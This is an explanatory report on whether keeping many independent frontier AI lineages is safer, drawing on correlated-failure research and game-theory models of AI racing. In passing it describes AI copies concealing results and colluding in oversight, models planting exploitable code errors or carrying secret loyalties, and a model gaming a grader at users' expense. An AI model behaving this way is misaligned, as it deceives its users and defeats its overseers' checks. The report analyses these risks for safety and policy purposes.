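# The practical costs of sustaining many independent frontier AI lineages

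## What an independent AI lineage is and what it is meant to protect against

An AI lineage is the family of models that descends from one developer's own base training, data and methods. Base training is the long, expensive first stage, in which the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and other material well. Later stages start from those weights and turn the model into an assistant, a coding agent or a research agent. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic's Claude models form one lineage and OpenAI's GPT models another.

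A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own products or operations, such as a bank that answers its customers through Claude. Many deployers rely on the same few frontier models, so a flaw in one lineage can appear in many places at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several systems fail together from one cause. Related models also increasingly work side by side. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, for instance, presents Neon as an orchestrator that directs several copies of a sister model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If Neon and Hydrogen share a blind spot, neither is well placed to notice it.

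The hope behind keeping several lineages is that their flaws will differ. This requires decorrelated failure, meaning that when one lineage fails, another is little more likely than usual to fail at the same time. Suppose two models each fail on one task in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail on one task in a hundred. If they always fail together, both fail on one task in ten, and the second model is useless as a check on the first.

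### Independence by degrees

Models with different names can belong to the same lineage. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Models from different companies can also share a lineage. Cognition, which sells coding agents, trained its SWE-2.1 model on top of an open-weight base (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to a report from The New Stack relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Models & labs*. Cognition's own training may have changed the model a good deal, but SWE-2.1 belongs to Moonshot's lineage because it began with whatever faults Moonshot's base training had left in the weights.

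Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, blurs the boundary further, because a model built on one lineage can acquire part of its behaviour from another without using that lineage's weights. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the exploitable defects of a large model can pass unnoticed to every model distilled from it. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. In another, members of the open-model community trained models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5.

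Even developers who train from scratch and copy nobody draw on much of the same public text, read the same research and buy the same chips. Independence from American suppliers is much of the French company Mistral's appeal, yet IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the company trained its latest flagship in its own European data centres on 3,800 processors from the American firm Nvidia. How much this overlap matters depends on the type of failure. A hardware fault or a halt in chip deliveries could stop several developers at once, but it would not give their models the same mistaken belief, as a poisoned document in a shared dataset could.

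*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree on individual cases. But it adds that standard training methods often fail to produce this diversity without deliberate intervention. Another lineage may therefore add little independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against measuring independence by the number of providers, because models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

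What "chance would predict" means is itself open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) starts from the simplest baseline, on which two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ are independent if they agree, on average, at the rate

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Suppose a test has ninety easy questions and ten that no present model can answer. Both models get the ninety right and the ten wrong, so their agreement is 100%, 18 points above the baseline, only because some questions are harder than others. A baseline that allowed for difficulty would show no excess agreement. The paper concludes that any verdict of "too much agreement" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions are compared. The same must hold for a claim that two lineages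 are independent.

### Who builds frontier models at the end of 2026

The usual measure is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models on coding, science, knowledge work and general ability. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Anthropic's best model scored 58 and OpenAI's 57, and Google came next at 50. By November, scores had risen and Google had moved up. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Google's newest model at 61, behind only Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

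The best recent evidence on some developers comes from Arena, a site where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese outlet's weekly digest of the Arena rankings, cautions that these votes reflect taste rather than ability. Europe's entry is Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model that the researcher Sebastian Raschka lists at 26 on the index.

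| Region | Developer | Leading model | Standing, October–November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Index 65 | PYMNTS |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Index above 61 | Artificial Analysis |
| United States | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Index 61 | Artificial Analysis |
| United States | Meta | Muse Wonder | Arena, overall: 4th | IT之家 |
| United States | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | Arena, web coding: 29th | IT之家 |
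| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index 46 | Artificial Analysis |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Arena, web coding: 9th | IT之家 |
| China | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Index 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Index 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| Europe | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Index 26 | Raschka |

Any such list goes out of date quickly. In July Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories above 50 on an older edition of the index, up from two in early June. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among laboratories, and eleven weeks later Google was third. The number of frontier lineages therefore depends on the month and on how far behind the leader a model can be and still count. At the end of November, a strict count gives three and a generous one gives all ten in the table, three of which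 score less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.2.

### What a sound lineage can do about a failed one

If there is only one AI lineage and its models have a serious hidden fault, such as planting exploitable errors in code or pursuing an aim that nobody gave them, every AI tool people might use to find the fault comes from that lineage too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines this problem in software security, where one model may write a program, another defend it and a third attack it to find holes. This arrangement gives assurance because the stages fail independently, but when all the models come from one source, the attacking model is likely to overlook holes that the writing model leaves. A checker from another lineage is more likely to find them, though how much more likely is uncertain. The paper cites two studies on this point, both still awaiting peer review, which found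 that diversity helps but found nothing close to independence.

Companies can also detect malpractice at other companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research organisation Forethought, argues that if Western projects merged into one, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and insiders could more easily build a secret loyalty into a model undetected.

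Models from a lineage without a particular fault can also refuse to cooperate with models that have it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* notes in its review of earlier work that agents built on the same model can react in unison to the same information, pass errors to one another and oversee one another badly. If a fault leads one copy to conceal a result, the copies that review its work may well conceal it too, without being persuaded. Separately trained models lack this built-in tendency to go along, so a scheme that needs every system in an organisation to cooperate is harder to carry out, provided the fault did not come from something the lineages share.

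Finally, if one lineage is flawed, deployers can switch to a sound one. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's November flagship highly intelligent but poorly aligned, tending to pursue what an AI grader would reward at the expense of what the user wanted. A deployer who shares this one commentator's opinion can move to a Claude or Gemini model of about the same ability. With only one lineage, they would have to keep using a model they distrust or do without.

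However, the replacement has to be good enough, and deployers have been getting used to the best models. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a paper from OpenAI, found that weekly requests per active business user to OpenAI's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. These are OpenAI's figures about its own customers, but if they are at all typical, a reserve lineage at half the leader's score could take over only part of the work. A developer who wants to offer a full replacement would therefore have to pay to stay near the frontier.

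Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question how dangerous uniformity is. They examine the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one type, in domains such as hiring and lending, and conclude that some common objections to it fail and that the rest have some force but are not decisive. They also warn against inferring that algorithmic monoculture is dangerous from the example of agriculture, where one disease can destroy a crop of a single variety. That warning is fair and applies here, but the case for several lineages does not depend on the analogy. It depends on a working system being able to catch or contain a broken one, and lenders who share a scoring rule are not using it to catch or contain each other.

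### Harms that need one failure and harms that need all

Whether more lineages make people safer depends on the harm. A one-is-enough harm occurs if any single lineage fails, so each added lineage is another chance for it to happen. The theft of a dangerous model's weights is an example, since a thief needs only one poorly secured lineage. An all-must-fail harm occurs only if every lineage fails together, because any sound lineage would prevent it, so adding lineages can make it less likely. Examples are a hidden fault that any sound lineage would expose in time and the loss of a service that any of several models could supply.

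Sustaining many independent AI lineages has five drawbacks. More competitors may speed up the race, with each developer cutting testing short for fear that a rival will release first. Developers duplicate effort, since each lineage needs its own chips, data and engineers to reach abilities that another lineage already has. The limited number of people able to study and test frontier models must divide their time among more of them, so each model gets less safety work. Every laboratory has to be secure, because a thief can choose the worst guarded. Deployers with more models to choose from may also pick a weaker or less-tested one because it is cheaper or refuses less.

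The effects of diversity are best assessed for each added lineage, rather than for diversity as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that each lineage has a 10% chance of failing over some period, independently of the others. With n lineages, the chance of a harm that requires only one failure (a one-is-enough harm) is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the chance of a harm that requires every lineage to fail (an all-must-fail harm) is 0.1ⁿ. Adding a second lineage cuts the all-must-fail risk from 10% to 1% but raises the one-is-enough risk from 10% to 19%. A third cuts the all-must-fail risk by only 0.9 percentage points and raises the one-is-enough risk by 8.1. A sixth cuts the all-must-fail risk by about 0.001 points and still raises the one-is-enough risk by 5.9.

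The arithmetic overstates the value of later lineages by assuming full independence. If all lineages share a flaw that has a 2% chance of making them fail together, adding more cannot reduce the risk that all fail below 2%. The arithmetic may also understate their value, because when two lineages disagree, an operator learns that something is wrong but not which model to believe, and a third can help settle it. The 10% figure can also change. Racing or thinly spread safety work would raise it for every lineage, including the existing ones, whereas rivals who scrutinise one another's models might lower it. Costs vary too. Google's next Gemini model continues work already under way, while a newcomer with the same ambition has to pay for its first base training before it can protect anyone.

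## How more competitors change speed and safety effort in models of the race

It is hard to test directly whether more competitors make the AI race faster and more careless, because nobody can rerun the past few years with one fewer laboratory. Economists and AI researchers use game theory instead. They give each competitor an aim and a choice, such as how much safety work to do, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice alone. Then they change the number of competitors and solve the game again. In most of these games, an extra competitor makes catastrophe more likely. The exceptions depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook, especially about what the newcomer brings with it.

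### Cutting safety to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

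The race also depends on two other numbers, μ and e. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so μ measures how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. At μ = 4, the largest possible gap in capability between two teams is four times what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

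Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. The benefit of the cut is therefore εse/μ. The cost arises only when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, and in that case it runs an extra disaster risk of ε. At equilibrium benefit and cost balance:

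se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is 1 − s, or

1 − μ/(en),

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team chooses complete safety. With e = μ = 1, disaster has a probability of 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

Adding teams affects a team's incentive to drop a precaution only by lowering the harm it can expect to suffer as a result. Dropping the precaution raises its chance of winning by ε/μ whether there are two teams or ten. But with ten teams it will probably lose anyway, in which case its own carelessness does it no harm.

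The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take risks to keep up and strong ones do not need to. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, and it needs only enough speed to make the chase pointless for the runner-up. It sets its safety at Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these probabilities of disaster:

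| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 4 | Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

In one row of the table, where teams know only their own capability, e = 0.5 and μ = 4, five teams run a slightly smaller risk of disaster than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and that a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At these values the mechanism is slightly different. A team takes risks only if its capability is below a threshold, which stiffer competition raises from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five. The winner is below the threshold more often with five teams (24% of the time) than with two (14%). But when the best of five teams is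 below the threshold, it is usually only a little below, so it causes a disaster one time in six, compared with one in three when there are two teams.

The exception is narrow because, under the formulas, five teams are safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8 at e = 0.5, or about 7.3 at e = 1. It also depends on teams not knowing where their rivals stand. Public rankings such as the Intelligence Index bring the present race closer to the table's bottom row, at least for released models. In that row, adding teams reduces safety because the best team's average lead over the second is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join.

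### One pool of resources for more firms

Teams in that model trade safety against speed, but they have no budget, so neither uses up chips or engineers that could have gone to the other. By contrast, firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Resources for speed raise a firm's chance of arriving first, while resources for safety lower the risk that AGI proves catastrophic but delay its arrival.

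If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts some from safety to speed, because each firm spends a larger share of its smaller budget on reaching AGI first. Total speed rises, and so does the risk of catastrophe given that some firm reaches AGI. Under this assumption, an extra lineage adds no resources and leads the industry to use its existing ones less safely.

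The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the risk is high enough to turn the expected value of reaching AGI from positive to negative. Firms still race above that number. Dziuda explains, in an account from Dziuda's university (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and that AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. Building it has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would stop. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected value of −0.4 × 20 = −8. Losing 2 is better than losing 8, so the firm races, and all its competitors reason the same way.

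Whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of competitors. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few competitors, they can also make it safer, because firms under less pressure spend part of the extra on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this effect reverses above the critical number, where more resources increase risk. A government that paid to keep many well-funded lineages going could therefore end up with more danger than one that gave the same support to a few.

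### The hurdle for accepting a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to hurry. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

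Gan adds up the danger over this period as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is the base of natural logarithms rather than enmity. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure at each level. In Gan's main scenario, the gain in knowledge outweighs the added exposure. The value of a month, V, is the reduction in H from one more month of delay, and it is larger when the laboratories are moving faster.

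A laboratory speeds up for as long as V stays below a certain hurdle. For N identical laboratories in a race, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The monthly discount rate, r, is what a laboratory gains by receiving its payoff a month earlier. A month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning commercial leadership against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. The symbol π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize for leadership. It equals Π/(Π + NB), where Π is that prize and B is what each laboratory is worth, win or lose, if no catastrophe occurs.

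The formula follows from what one laboratory gains and loses by arriving a month sooner. It gains r from the earlier payoff and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Arriving sooner also adds danger that threatens every laboratory's future, but the laboratory counts only its own loss, V/N. It stops speeding up when this loss equals its gains, V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

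A common rule that sets one research share for all laboratories gives a much lower hurdle, r. Some laboratory wins the prize whatever the common pace, so the prize gives no reason to hurry, and the calculation includes the whole danger. The difference between the two hurdles has two parts. One is the hazard externality, (N − 1)r, which exists because each laboratory ignores the danger it imposes on the others. The other is the contest for the prize, κ(N − 1)π, which exists because a head start raises one laboratory's chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances, with no gain to the industry as a whole.

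In the main scenario there are three laboratories, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. Discounting contributes 0.25 points to the hurdle, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5, about 8.3% a month in all. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Gan then varies the number of laboratories, keeping the prize at three times B:

| Arrangement | Hurdle, % a month | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
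|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 10.6 or 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a single laboratory, N − 1 is zero and the hurdle falls to r, so a monopolist would behave as if it were under the common rule. With these numbers, the second laboratory accounts for most of the increase in the probability of catastrophe, raising it from 6% to 53%. The third adds 22 percentage points. The fourth adds only 6, partly because the laboratories have by then reached the 95% limit on capability research spending and can't go faster.

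These figures are not forecasts, and the 75% for three laboratories is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a worked example, the group had used its own judgment to set an 18-month takeoff, a 75% probability of catastrophe and three companies. Gan assumed the size of the prize and then fitted κ so that three racing laboratories would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The model calculates how the other rows differ from the three-laboratory row.

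Those gaps depend heavily on the racing risk assumed at the start. If it is 25%, refitting the model gives a risk of 3.8% under a common rule, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. No value of κ reproduces the assumed race when the racing risk is below about 12%, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. A reader who puts the risk in that range can learn little from the table except the direction of the effect.

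The 6% figure is also an extreme case, since the laboratories would have to almost stop capability research and let the takeoff last nearly six years. If the rule could delay arrival by a year at most, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, not far below the probability when two laboratories race.

The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other. Three laboratories would run a 12% risk with the hazard externality alone and a 33% risk with the contest alone. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule therefore depends on which force Gan removes first, averaging 65% across the two orders. At the lower starting risk it averages 44%, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause.

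### Safety effort and one-sided restraint

More safety research does not solve the problem in this model, because laboratories respond by racing faster. A laboratory that knows its rivals are safer has less to fear from a fast race but just as much to gain from winning. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, three racing laboratories raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

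One laboratory slowing down alone does not help much either. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment to go slower also leads rivals to slow down and can leave every firm better off.

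Gan finds that when one laboratory in an equal race slows down slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize, Π, is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of laboratories. This condition always holds for two laboratories, but the prize must be more than three times B for three laboratories, eight times for four and fifteen times for five. As the number of laboratories grows, rivals are thus more likely to see one laboratory's caution as an opportunity.

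### Hazard that comes with each new laboratory

Gan's main results assume that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many laboratories it has. When a fourth laboratory joins, each laboratory's share of the hazard therefore falls from a third to a quarter. This assumption isolates the effect of incentives, but it is unrealistic, since adding a fourth frontier model does not make the other three less dangerous.

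Gan therefore also fixes the hazard of each frontier, so that every laboratory brings its own. The hazard externality's contribution to the hurdle then no longer grows with N. The contest's contribution becomes proportional to

(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB).

The first factor rises with N, because a laboratory in a larger field is less likely to win without extra speed. The second falls, because each laboratory's expected share of the prize shrinks while its stake in survival, B, does not. With the prize at three times B, the product of the two factors is 0.30 for two laboratories, 0.33 for three, 0.32 for four and 0.30 for five. Beyond three, each laboratory has slightly less reason to hurry. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because more laboratories can fail and catastrophe is a one-is-enough harm, in the terms of the previous section.

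The same expression, rearranged, appears in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), but leads to the opposite conclusion. In the model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger in the competition that follows, but if the loosest system passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Another developer therefore adds no direct danger if its restrictions are no looser than the others'. It also weakens the temptation to loosen restrictions, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a larger field. If each developer would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning, two developers is the worst number, and each additional one makes the outcome safer.

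This result is the strongest theoretical support for having many lineages once there are two, but it applies to the safest equilibrium, which developers would have to reach. Polborn points out that complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, since no developer can reduce a risk that the others are already running.

Whether laboratories share one danger or each add a separate one depends on how AI might go wrong. If the danger is a level of capability that nobody knows how to control, it resembles Polborn's threshold, and the third laboratory to reach it adds little risk. If the danger is a faulty training run or a stolen model, Gan's variant fits better, because each laboratory adds its own risk. Both kinds of danger are plausible, so an argument for more lineages that assumes only the shared threshold leaves out some of the risk.

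### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, the pressure to race disappears without any limit on speed if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from a single shared frontier. The contest ends because no laboratory can get ahead. The hazard externality also disappears, because each laboratory's research brings every laboratory's arrival forward equally, so it weighs the full danger against the full benefit. The hurdle falls to r, however many laboratories there are.

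Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this: publishers delay releases, which gives them a head start; laboratories keep some research private; and rivals abroad can read what is published. Laboratories that build on the same findings as soon as they appear will also probably come to share methods, and with them faults. Full publication might therefore remove much of the disadvantage of having many laboratories, but also some of the protection that several lineages provide.

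### Rivals that hold each other back

Shared danger may restrain competitors, as in some accounts of nuclear deterrence. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Several heads of AI companies said in September 2026 that they wished to do so. In the model, each firm continuously adjusts its speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (an all-out race), and can observe and respond to what the other does. Safety, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

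A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety moves faster by 1 − g. The outcome depends on how the hazard of an all-out race compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is profitable even when both firms do it, so neither has a reason to hold back. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm that is ahead does better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never will, so an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, firms will race if they expect a race, but if they expect restraint they can sustain it through the threat that any departure sets off a permanent race. This middle range is wide when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, running from 0.5 to 1.

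Restraint thus becomes easier as the danger grows, if the firms recognise the danger. Faster progress on safety and more patience also help. Gan finds so little restraint partly because each laboratory in that model fixes one research share for the whole period. The laboratories cannot observe a rival and respond, so they cannot make threats. Gan acknowledges that strategies that respond to events could change the results.

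Secrecy weakens this kind of restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys its new model, after a lag L. A firm that races secretly then builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. Restraint is possible at any lag when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and impossible when the hazard is below the lower one. Between the cutoffs, restraint may survive only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could help by shortening the lag.

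This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close just leads them to take more risks. Firms that can respond to each other over time can use the same knowledge to catch and punish a firm that cheats.

The model has only two firms, so it does not show how well restraint would hold among six. Restraint would probably be harder to sustain with more firms, because any one of them can set off the race and each has to notice hidden progress at all the others. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that the hopeful result applies to a world with many lineages.

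In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of a bigger catastrophe does not slow the race even between two competitors, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that decides when to deploy. The cancellation makes sense if a player faces the same risk whether it or a rival goes first. It does not hold for a leader who can make everyone safer by pausing, as the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. When several laboratories are about level, a pause by one does not hold back the frontier, so a closely matched field looks more like the case in which danger deters nobody.

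Differences between lineages may also reduce the pressure to deploy quickly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it first. A system that reaches the market early wins a larger share. The paper finds a race to the bottom more likely when the two technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together. A firm gains most from releasing early if its rival's system is also safe, because only then is there a competitor to take customers from. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when the chances are independent, and 80% of the time when the systems are always safe or unsafe together. Firms whose lineages are more independent of each other therefore have a little less reason to rush.

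However, Choi and colleagues find that when the technologies are perfectly correlated and testing is imprecise, firms may instead hold back too much, each hoping to learn from the other's release. Independence also weakens this motive, because a rival's experience then reveals less about a firm's own system.

### What a new competitor brings with it

The models disagree about the effect of another competitor largely because they add different things when they add one:

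| Model | What another competitor brings | Whose conduct decides the danger | Effect of more competitors on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Another draw of capability, with no budget | The winner's | Higher, except when teams know only their own capability and ability counts for a lot |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No new resources, in the case of a fixed industry pool | That of the firm that reaches AGI | Higher |
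| Gan, main case | Its own full computing power, but no extra hazard at a given pace | Every laboratory's | Higher |
| Gan, hazard fixed per frontier | Its own full computing power and its own hazard | Every laboratory's | Higher in all calculated cases |
| Polborn | Another contender, with restraint free of charge | The most reckless developer's | Lower beyond two, if the prize is small |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing, as there are always two firms | The leader's | Not modelled |

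When firms share a fixed pool of resources, each new entrant leaves every firm with less to spend, which slows its own work. In Gan's model, a new laboratory arrives fully equipped and the existing ones lose nothing. Real entrants fall somewhere between these two cases. In the short run, chips and experienced researchers are scarce, so much of what a new laboratory acquires is likely to come at the expense of existing ones. Over several years, a newcomer can draw in money that would not otherwise have gone to AI, and suppliers can build more chips. Subsidising extra lineages with new public money would be closer to Gan's case.

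None of the five models in the table includes the benefit that several lineages are meant to bring, which is that a sound lineage could detect or contain the failure of another. The rising risks in these models are therefore an estimate of one disadvantage of diversity, not of its net effect.

The models also mostly assume that a new entrant is as strong as the existing competitors. In Gan's model, a fourth laboratory has the same computing power and the same chance of winning as the other three. At the end of 2026, most developers outside the leading three are far behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team can see every other team's capability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a new team that finishes third or lower has no effect on it. A lagging lineage would then intensify the race very little, whereas one close enough to the frontier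 to replace the leader if it failed would also give the leader a reason to hurry.

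## Evidence that rivalry changes how developers behave

Game theory can show that a close rival gives a developer a reason to hurry, but not that developers act on it. The evidence that they do is indirect and comes from a laboratory game, another competitive field, and what AI companies have written and done.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after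 the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned, but only if they won or tied. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

If a race with a maximum risk of 60% lasts nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright but has a 60% chance of losing everything, so their expected score is about 49. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, always choosing Safe earns about 5 points and always choosing Unsafe earns about 27. If these are the only two strategies, each player does best by matching the rival's choice.

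Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and those predictions failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, seem to have taken more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

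The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not predicted. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After a rival's unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high as after a safe one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

That result is less certain than it looks. The regression that the researchers planned in advance gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking. In that regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds that a player who had just played safe will play unsafe next by only about 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the equivalent main regression. The effect also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some pairs may have played more recklessly throughout, which would make the two players' moves similar even if neither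 was reacting to the other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. When a player had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with that player more likely to play Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

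Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment cannot show what a third would change. Nobody played alone, so it also cannot show the effect of having a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. One could extrapolate that if people do tend to match a rival's risks, a larger field might still be more dangerous, because it is more likely to include someone reckless for others to match.

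### Biologists in a hurry

Scientists who race to publish have more at stake than players in an online game. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the care a team took separately from the importance of its protein.

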